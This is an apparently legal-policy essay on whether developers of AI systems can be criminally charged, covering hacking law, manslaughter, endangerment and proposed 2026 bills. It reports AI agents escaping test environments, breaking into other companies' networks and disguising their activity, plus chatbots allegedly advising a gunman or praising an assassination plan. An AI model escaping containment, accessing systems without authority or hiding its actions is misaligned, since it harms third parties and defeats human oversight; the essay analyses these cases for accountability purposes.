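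The case would be much stronger against someone who found out while the intrusion was under way. Suppose the engineer looks at the logs, sees that the agents are inside another company's network, and keeps the evaluation running because the results are interesting. She now knows the facts that make the access unauthorized, and she controls the machines carrying it out. In a real investigation, much would depend on who read which logs and when. The agents' attempts to disguise their activity would help the humans' defence.

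The CFAA also makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but the access that leads to the damage must still be intentional, as when a hacker breaks into a server on purpose and carelessly crashes it. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If he meant the CFAA, the requirement of intentional access is a serious obstacle.

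Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company to have such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do, but that no company can say so after the second, third or fourth. California has since alleged in a civil suit that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July break-in, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If that is right, and if particular managers read about the earlier incidents, those managers could not credibly say that the break-in was a complete surprise.

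However, knowing that another escape might happen is different from knowing that one is happening. A carmaker with millions of cars on the road can be practically certain that some will be in fatal crashes, but the law does not treat its executives as having knowingly killed the victims. Kajunju's argument would be strongest if escapes were so frequent that the next test was practically certain to produce one. Even then, a prosecutor would need to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a particular computer, not just that they foresaw access to some unknown one. Past incidents are better evidence of recklessness, so they are more useful for manslaughter and endangerment charges than for hacking charges.

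Federal officials have differed on whom they would investigate. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. As of September 24, the FBI had not announced any investigation of the hacks.

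At least one state inquiry names an individual. In August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, began investigating both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But this is far from charging Altman with hacking. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Marshall's office is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls broke consumer protection law.

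### Involuntary manslaughter

If the agents had instead disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person's conduct caused the death and that this person was reckless or criminally negligent. She would no longer need to show that any human meant to enter the hospital's network.

The conduct element of a crime would be easy to prove against someone who ordered a test or a release. It would be harder to prove against someone who failed to act, because criminal law punishes an omission only if the person had a legal duty to act. A manager who did not install a monitoring system might have such a duty under a statute or contract, but a colleague who noticed its absence and said nothing probably would not.

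The precedents on state of mind are mixed. Just Security recounts how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire killed three people in a Pinto. They argued that executives had known about the flaw and accepted the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company or its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

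The California case *People v. Knoller* is more encouraging for a prosecutor. Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to control them, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. A jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder. On the murder charge, the California Supreme Court held that the kind of malice at issue requires awareness that one is endangering another person's life.

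An executive who reads repeated reports of escaping agents and relaxes the containment anyway would somewhat resemble Knoller. But her dogs had already bitten someone, which made a fatal attack easier to foresee than deaths caused by agents that, in the 2026 incidents, had broken into computers. A prosecutor would need evidence that the executive realized an escape could lead to patients' deaths as well as stolen data, or, for criminal negligence, that any reasonable person in his position would have realized it.

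To prove causation, the prosecution must show that the death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the link between the two is not too remote. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless person can be responsible for a result she did not specifically foresee if it involves the same kind of harm as the risk she disregarded and is not too remote or accidental. An executive who knew that escaped AI agents might kill people by shutting down a power station could not easily avoid liability if the agents killed people by shutting down a hospital instead. An executive who was aware only of the risk of leaked passwords would have a better argument against liability for those deaths.

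Another person's free choice can break the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The court reasoned that the user was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug. On similar reasoning, if a user jailbroke a model and used it to attack a hospital, the user would have caused the deaths, not the developer's staff. US courts vary in how far they follow this approach, and some put more weight on whether the other person's act was foreseeable.

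An autonomous agent's choice should not break the chain of causation as a person's can. The rule in *Kennedy* assumes that a free and informed person is responsible for what he does, and no such person intervenes when an agent leaves its test environment without human help. A court would more likely treat the agent like Knoller's dogs, whose attack did not relieve their owner of responsibility. An agent's autonomy helps developers contest the mental element, because they may not know what the agent is doing, but it helps them less in contesting causation.

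### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In spring 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over help that ChatGPT allegedly gave to a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors had reviewed the man's conversations with the chatbot. Uthmeier alleged that it had advised the man on ammunition, on whether a gun would be useful at short range, and on when and where on campus he would encounter more people, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that it had shared information with law enforcement, Newsday reported.

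Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). But ChatGPT is not a person, and the people who built it did not take part in its conversation with the gunman. Aiding a crime generally requires intending that it succeed, and Uthmeier does not allege in the announcement that anyone at OpenAI wanted the gunman to kill people or even knew about him.

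Two US prosecutions described by Just Security show how much evidence of intent prosecutors usually need. At Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, staff edited the advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached customers on getting past moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty, and three more were convicted at trial. The government also charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers. A company that offers one chatbot to the whole public looks more like FedEx than Backpage, unless someone there adapts the product for criminals.

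English law has the same problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". Police arrested Chail in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not focus on the liability of the company behind the app. Very little encouragement can make a human an accessory in England. The Court of Appeal has indicated that replying "oh goody" to a man who said he would kill his wife would be enough encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime.

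Florida prosecutors might have a better chance with a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence. They have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on cooperation with the police. These documents could help show whether a particular manager knew that ChatGPT was helping people plan violence and did almost nothing about it. But the gunman's own choice to shoot would be a serious obstacle to proving causation.

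Uthmeier has presented the investigation as an inquiry into whether OpenAI as a company is criminally responsible, and his announcement names no individual as a target. But the subpoena covers organization charts listing executives and senior managers on three dates, and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT, which would help investigators find both witnesses and suspects. He filed a civil suit against OpenAI on June 1 and made a new filing in it in September (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). By then he had announced no criminal charges, and he was also asking for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes (WFSU News, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*).

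### Who is at fault when a machine is unpredictable?

Scholars were debating these problems long before the Hugging Face incident. In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine does harm and its manufacturer could neither predict nor control it. If nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do, it seems unfair to blame anyone. Just Security makes a similar point about generative AI, whose unpredictability arguably shields developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge.

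Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) examined criminal liability for harm caused by self-driving cars in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* They argued that a machine's unpredictability can count against the people responsible for it, because someone who puts a learning machine on public roads can foresee that it may do something harmful, even if she cannot say what. Taken literally, this would make her negligent almost every time the machine killed someone, however careful she had been. They thought this went too far for a technology with large social benefits, and proposed limiting negligence liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures to control the risks.

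That limit would also make sense in the Hugging Face case. Nobody would be guilty merely because an agent did something surprising. A court would ask whether the people in charge had properly contained and monitored the agents and fixed the weaknesses revealed by earlier tests. But the argument from social benefit is weaker for frontier AI than for cars. A regulator can compare the death rate of self-driving cars with that of human drivers, but has no similar baseline for deciding whether the benefits of a new frontier model justify a small chance of disaster.

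*The AI Criminal Mastermind* favours a stricter approach, partly because AI agents can now hire people through online platforms to carry out physical tasks. A worker who delivers a package without knowing that it is part of a crime is legally an "innocent agent" and is usually not guilty. Whoever sent the worker would normally be guilty, but here the sender is an AI agent, which has no legal personhood. The paper rejects punishing the AI as impractical. For developers, it proposes corporate governance duties and strict liability offences covering public harm and systemic risks.

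Strict liability would solve the prosecutor's problem of proof, but people who had been careful would also be convicted. This is easier to defend when the penalty is a fine on a company than a prison sentence for an engineer. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm has also urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, and that two senators plan a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers.

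Another difficulty is that employees of a large developer each know different things, which business ethicists call the problem of many hands. One engineer may know how often a model escapes, a sales manager may know that a customer's network connects to hospitals, and an executive may know neither. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew to convict a company. A prosecutor cannot combine employees' knowledge this way to convict an individual, who must personally have had the guilty state of mind.

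### Can endangerment law cover a catastrophe that has not happened?

Manslaughter requires a death, which is an obvious defect for people who fear that AI could kill millions. Reckless endangerment seems to fix this. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person commits the offence by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Firing a gun towards a crowded street is an example, even if the bullet hits no one.

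A prosecutor could easily prove that some executives were aware of a general risk. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The defence could reasonably argue that a view about AI as a whole does not prove awareness of a substantial risk from a particular training run or release.

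Proving that the risk was substantial is much harder. Judges and jurors know how dangerous bullets are from centuries of human experience, but nobody has similar experience of AI catastrophes, and experts disagree enormously about how likely they are. The prosecution would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so testimony from a few credible experts who thought the danger negligible might be enough for an acquittal.

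The size of the possible harm also makes it harder to judge whether a risk is substantial. Suppose that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, which suggests a substantial risk, but in a world of 8 billion people, the chance that the release kills any given person is about 1 in 80 million. The Model Penal Code sets no numerical threshold and refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, so a court could take the scale of the harm into account, though it would have little precedent to guide it.

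The risk must also be unjustifiable, and taking it must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. An executive could point out that legislators know about catastrophic risk and have chosen to regulate frontier models rather than ban them. California's SB 53 would help an executive who followed the company's published safety framework, but if he ignored it, a prosecutor could use the framework to show how far he had departed from the company's own standard.

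Endangerment law is better suited to demonstrated dangers. If tests showed that an agent regularly attacked hospital equipment when online, and a manager connected it to the internet anyway, a jury could understand the danger without any theory of superintelligence. A prosecution over the risk of human extinction would be far more speculative, and the maximum sentence under the Code would be a year.

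### The four people in the release case

Now assume that one of the hospital's patients died. The four are probably not guilty of computer intrusion, because none of them knew the model was entering the hospital's network. Manslaughter is a more serious possibility, and endangerment is an alternative in states where it is a crime.

The chief executive is the most exposed to criminal liability. If he heard the figure of 1.5% and the advice to delay, he knew that the model could escape. But prosecutors would also have to connect escape with death. At a rate of 1.5%, a million runs would produce about 15,000 escapes. If one escape in 10,000 kills someone, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is about 78%. If one escape in 10 million does, the chance is about 0.15%. Nobody at the company measured how often an escape would kill someone, so a jury would have to infer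 what he thought from his messages and from what the head of safety told him.

If the chief executive heard only that the safety team had "some open questions", recklessness would be difficult to prove unless he had deliberately avoided the details. Criminal negligence, which is enough for involuntary manslaughter in California, would be easier to prove, because a reasonable chief executive would probably have asked what the questions were. But if a user had jailbroken the model and used it to attack the hospital, the chief executive might escape liability for the death even if he had known the details.

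If the company could not release the model without the chief technology officer's signature, and she signed after reading the report, she helped cause the death and may have been reckless. If she signed without reading it, she may have been criminally negligent. If the chief executive would have released the model without her signature, it is much harder to show that her signing helped cause the death.

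The head of safety recommended waiting, which is close to the opposite of disregarding the risk. A prosecutor would need to show that the head of safety had a legal duty to do more, such as using a formal power to block the release. The engineer ran the tests and reported the escapes, so there is little basis for charging her. Her report would probably be the most important evidence against the chief executive.

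## Proposed new crimes for AI developers

In the release case, prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone unless a patient died. Between August and October 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, two pairs of lawmakers, a state attorney general and a policy researcher proposed new crimes that would not depend on a death. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would clearly expose individuals to prison. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, probably would too, depending on how it defines a developer. The proposals from Florida's attorney general and the researcher would punish only companies.

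### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced their bill on October 1, according to a news release distributed by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking law, to create criminal and civil liability for the operators and developers of AI agents. A company that tests its own agents, as OpenAI was doing in July, is both a developer, because it builds the agents, and an operator, because it runs them.

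Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes the operator's offence as knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". An AI agent has no state of mind in law, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to cause damage recklessly. It is also unclear what the operator has to know. On Mills's wording, knowing that one is running the agent might be enough. A Chinese-language news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes operators who know that their agent will cause the damage. Suppose a shopkeeper knowingly runs an agent to collect competitors' prices, with no idea that it will hack anyone, and it breaks into a competitor's server. She might be guilty on Mills's description but would be innocent on 葉's.

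Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what their agent could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove intentional access, which is the main obstacle to a prosecution under the present CFAA. But this would be a low standard of fault for a crime. Hawley said when he previewed the bill on September 29 that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). However, a developer who only "had reason to know" may be negligent rather than reckless, and the descriptions of the bill don't mention any requirement that the negligence be gross.

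The knowledge requirement would exclude few developers, because the hacks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed give every frontier developer reason to know that its agents might be able to hack. In practice, a case would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

Accounts of the bill don't make clear whether "developer" includes employees. The CFAA defines "person" to include both individuals and companies, so if the amendment covers any person who develops an agent, it covers engineers unless it excludes them. The sponsors also seem to want individuals to be liable. 葉 reports that Murphy said executives could face jail if their products cause damage. Hawley told a Senate hearing that when a recklessly made product does serious harm, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", though he may have been thinking of companies.

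A defence lawyer could reply that employers put safeguards in place, which no single engineer can do. Courts are supposed to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so an engineer might win that argument. If "developer" meant only the company, prosecutors could still try to charge an executive with conspiracy or with aiding the company's crime. But they would usually have to prove intent, the difficulty the bill is meant to avoid.

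The release case shows why the definition matters. The customer who ran the model was its operator, but had no particular reason to expect a fourth escape if the developer never mentioned the first three. The developer knew about them and released the model against the advice of its own head of safety, so a jury could easily find its safeguards unreasonable. If everyone who helps to build or test a model counts as a developer, the offence would also cover the evaluation engineer, who had no power to delay the release. Her knowledge would be the easiest to prove, because she counted the escapes herself. Congress could avoid this by limiting the offence to people with authority over the safeguards.

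The reports do not give a maximum sentence. Under the existing CFAA, intentionally breaking into a computer and recklessly damaging it carries up to five years in prison for a first offence if the harm is serious, such as losses of at least $5,000 or an injury. The new offences might carry similar penalties. The bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers. States normally enforce federal statutes through civil suits, so the Justice Department would probably still bring the criminal cases.

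Hawley defends the bill by arguing that agents are products, and that a company that makes one recklessly should answer for the damage if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank. He expects this to make companies more careful. Most Republicans on his subcommittee emphasized competition with China instead. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa, for example, said that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. This objection applies to AI regulation in general, but it is weaker against a rule about reasonable safeguards than against a ban, because a company could comply with the rule and still build powerful agents.

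President Trump preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding", Roll Call reported. Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill by October 1 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

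### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules. After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

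*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary of their bill, lists a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to circumvent either rule. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves the company or revokes its right to do business. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the introduced bill allows 20 years "in some cases", so lesser violations may carry shorter sentences.

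The summary treats persons and entities separately and applies the ban to anyone who develops or deploys a banned system. On its face this covers a junior engineer as well as a chief executive. Unlike manslaughter or endangerment, the offence punishes taking part in a banned activity, however carefully the person acted. If the invented company had released its model during the pause, and the model was large enough to count as advanced AI, the chief executive could be guilty even if the hospital had never had a problem. The engineer and the head of safety might also be at risk, because testing a model is arguably part of developing it. Their warnings would be no defence unless the bill made an exception for safety work.

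The summary does not specify a state of mind. Federal courts usually presume that a serious crime requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct illegal, so a prosecutor would probably have to prove that the defendant knew what kind of system she was building. An engineer who sincerely believed that her model fell short of superintelligence would then have a defence to the main charge. She would have less protection against a charge of attempt, which requires that she intended to build such a system and took a substantial step towards it. That intention would be unusually easy to prove where the employer's name refers to superintelligence, as with Meta's Superintelligence Labs division and the company Safe Superintelligence.

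#### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors say a 20-year maximum is "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but they do not name a statute. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing or making an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison, which is already above the sponsors' maximum, and up to life.

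The 20-year figure does match the penalty for another federal crime, wilfully participating in or knowingly supporting a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. But an AI company that broke the pause by training an advanced model before the department allowed it would be more like a company that built a reactor without a licence. The Atomic Energy Act punishes that with up to 10 years in prison, unless the defendant meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

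The comparison is also weaker because an AI researcher may train a model to write software and find out only afterwards what else it can do. A physicist working on an atomic weapon would almost certainly know it, since the Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one.

#### Would present models count?

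The September 3 summary defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By late 2026 the best models could write software, translate, do mathematics and answer professional exam questions at least as well as most people. Those tasks arguably count as a broad range, and the definition requires only that a system match human performance. A prosecutor who read it literally could argue that the leading companies were already selling superintelligence.

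The sponsors evidently did not mean the permanent ban to cover today's best models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents superintelligence as something companies have yet to build. A ban that covered today's best models would also make the temporary pause on them almost pointless, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

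The introduced bill seems to be narrower. Stan describes its definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti also uses "exceeds". This helps, but it does not specify which humans the model has to beat. If a model outperformed the average adult at 70 of 100 cognitive tasks and the leading expert at 15, it would be a superintelligence compared with the average adult but not with the expert. The result also depends on who chose the tasks.

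A second definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. In the September 3 summary, this included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A disinformation campaign could undermine a government without disempowering humanity, so the word "undermining" might cover far weaker systems than the rest of the definition does. News reports on the introduced bill mention the destruction or disempowerment of humanity but not the phrase about the U.S. government. Even without that phrase, nobody can safely test conclusively whether a model meets the definition.

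The pause is much clearer than the ban. Stan reports that it applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins. Training a standard language model takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is over the limit. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the limit in 2023. If the bill became law, prosecutors would probably rely on the pause far more than on the ban, at least at first.

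#### Reasons for and against

Sanders argues that the leaders of the major AI companies admit they do not fully understand their own technology. In his press release, he notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, and he quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate. The bill would in effect make such promises compulsory. Some employees at AI companies support the bill, though it could send people in their position to prison. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

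The usual objection is that China would continue if the United States stopped. Sanders replied that the two countries would have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear arms. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them, so the objection still has some merit. Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the Hawley-Murphy bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

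### Florida's plan for chatbot companies

On September 8, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said he would ask the state legislature to make AI companies criminally liable when their products aid crimes. Reynolds (2026), in *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*, reports that the plan would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that "participates in a crime". It would mainly target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida.

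No individual would go to prison under Uthmeier's proposal. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) also describes the penalties as aimed at corporations. Uthmeier has asked for lists of executives and staff in his criminal investigation of OpenAI, so the investigation might extend to individuals, unlike the proposal.

The plan as reported includes no mental element, so taken literally it would be extremely broad. Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot when the last train leaves a suburb and uses the answer to plan his escape. The chatbot has helped with a crime, but nobody at the company could have recognized the question as dangerous. A ticket clerk who gave the same answer would be innocent because she did not intend to help a burglar. A workable bill would have to say what the company should have known or done, and whether "distributes"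 covers an app store that offers the chatbot for download.

Uthmeier wants to act quickly because he expects AI to become more advanced, and he warned that it would soon be too late. He said the plan was not a ban on AI. He had spoken to interested lawmakers by September, but unless someone calls a special session, the legislature cannot consider a bill until its regular session begins in March 2027.

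Criminal penalties on companies can attract wide support. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act, which would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill specifies the harmful chatbot conduct, so it is much easier to apply than a rule about participating in crime.

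### A crime of failing to prevent harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) offers a more developed version of corporate criminal liability. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, bases it on the UK's failure-to-prevent offences. Under these, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe, facilitates tax evasion or commits fraud, unless the company had suitable procedures to prevent this. The 2023 fraud offence applies only to large organizations. The prosecution must prove that an associated person committed fraud intending to benefit the organization. The organization is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances.

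To convict an AI company under Slabe's proposal, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute. Deployment would include internal use, so a company could be convicted over agents it was still testing. The prosecutor would not have to prove what the AI or any employee knew or intended. The company would be acquitted if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

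The reversed burden of proof would make a large difference in close cases. Suppose the jurors think there is a 60% chance that a company's precautions were unreasonable. In an ordinary criminal trial they would have to acquit, because 60% is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under this proposal they would convict, because the company has not shown that its precautions were more likely than not to be reasonable. Slabe argues that the reversal is justified because the company has the evidence, such as logs and internal emails, while an outsider may have no idea how it contained its agents.

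In the release case, the invented company would have trouble with this defence. If the harm from disabling the hospital's computers was above the threshold, the company would have to explain why releasing the model was reasonable when its head of safety had advised waiting until the team understood the escapes. The four individuals could not be guilty of the new crime, whatever they knew. Slabe thinks convicting the company would still affect them, because shareholders lose money and officers' careers and reputations suffer. But the people who suffer from a fine may not be the people who made the decision, especially if some of the decision-makers have moved to another company.

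Slabe rejects two alternatives. One, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, is to treat a company's AI as if it were an employee, so that the existing US rule on corporate crime would make the company responsible for the AI's conduct. Slabe objects that this rule ignores how good the company's safeguards were. He adds that prosecutors would have to fit the AI's conduct to the elements of an existing crime and infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, which would be difficult and expensive to prove.

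He also rejects strict criminal liability, although he sympathizes with strict liability in civil cases, where the aim is to compensate victims. A conviction is supposed to express condemnation, and he argues that it would lose some of its meaning if courts convicted companies that had done everything right. Strict criminal liability might also deter useful work. Society loses little if strict rules deter some transport of nuclear waste, which serves one narrow purpose, but AI has many beneficial uses.

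An American version of the offence Slabe proposes might face a constitutional challenge. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed states to make defendants prove some defences, but prosecutors must still prove every element of the crime. Slabe describes his offence as "in substance" one of negligence with the burden of proof reversed. A company's lawyers would quote that description to argue that negligence is an element, which the government has to prove. Congress could reply that the crime consists of causing serious harm with an AI system, and that reasonable precautions are an excuse. The outcome is hard to predict.

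The proposal also has the same weakness as manslaughter, which is that prosecutors can act only after serious harm. It might make companies more careful beforehand, but it would be useless after a catastrophe that left no functioning courts. As of late August, it was one researcher's proposal, and no legislator had introduced it.

### Earlier plans and the idea of "postericide"

Proposals to imprison people for dangerous AI development predate the Hugging Face incident. In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan that the US State Department had commissioned but did not endorse. It recommended civil and criminal liability and a federal agency to license the most powerful models. TIME reported that the plan also urged officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), possibly with jail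 time for violators. A month later the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, released a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which also combined a permit system with criminal penalties. Congress adopted neither plan.

Both plans treated AI crime mainly as breaking licensing rules. In *Endangering humanity: an international crime?* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argued that international law should recognize a far more general crime, "postericide", which a person commits by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction of humanity. She was writing mainly about climate change, and has suggested that investigators look at people who organized and funded climate science denial. Conduct can count as postericide even if humanity survives, so the crime could be prosecuted.

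If applied to AI, the offence would reach individuals and would fit the fear of extinction better than any crime in the *Model Penal Code*. An executive who went ahead with a training run for commercial reasons, believing it had a serious chance of killing everyone, is close to what McKinnon has in mind. But proving that the conduct was "fit" to cause extinction would be about as hard as proving a substantial risk under endangerment law. Unlike the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature, the effect of one more training run on the chance of extinction cannot be measured.

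The choice of court would also affect who could be prosecuted. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies. The United States is not a member, so in practice the court could not reach an American executive who did all her work in California. Britain is a member, so if it accepted an amendment creating the crime, staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could be exposed to prosecution while their American competitors were not.

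The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Conduct | State of mind | Penalty | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act: operators | Companies and probably individuals | Running an agent that causes hacking damage | Knowledge, but reports differ on what the operator must know | Criminal and civil; maximum not reported | Announced October 1, 2026, and reported as introduced |
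| AI Agent Accountability Act: developers | Companies and perhaps employees | Failing to use reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knowledge, or reason to know, of the agent's capabilities | Criminal and civil; maximum not reported | Same bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Individuals and companies | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or breaking the pause | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years for individuals; "corporate death penalty" for companies | Introduced September 23, 2026 |
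| Florida attorney general's plan | Companies | Owning, controlling or distributing an AI product that participates in a crime | None reported | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension in Florida | No bill as of September 2026; regular session begins March 2027 |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Companies | Developing and deploying a system that causes serious harm | None, but the company can prove reasonable precautions | Conviction and court-ordered reform; no fine specified | Published August 2026; not a bill |
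| Gladstone AI and Center for AI Policy plans | Individuals and companies | Mainly breaches of licensing rules | Depends on the offence | Could include prison | Published 2024; not adopted |
| Postericide | Individuals | Conduct fit to cause human extinction | Intent or recklessness | Not specified | Academic proposal |

### Vagueness and fair notice

The US Constitution does not allow Congress or a state to punish people under a criminal law so vague that ordinary people have to guess what it prohibits. Courts call this the void-for-vagueness doctrine. It is meant to give people fair notice of what is illegal, and to stop police and prosecutors from deciding for themselves what the law prohibits. The second purpose matters for AI because there are only a few frontier developers, and a vague law would let an attorney general single out one of them for a ruinous prosecution.

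A law can use the word "reasonable" without being too vague. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, although guilt depended on whether a restraint of trade was unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating how a jury will later judge a matter of degree. Eight years later, in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.*, the Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities such as sugar. Judges could draw on earlier law to decide whether a restraint of trade was unreasonable, but they had no similar guidance on what price was fair.

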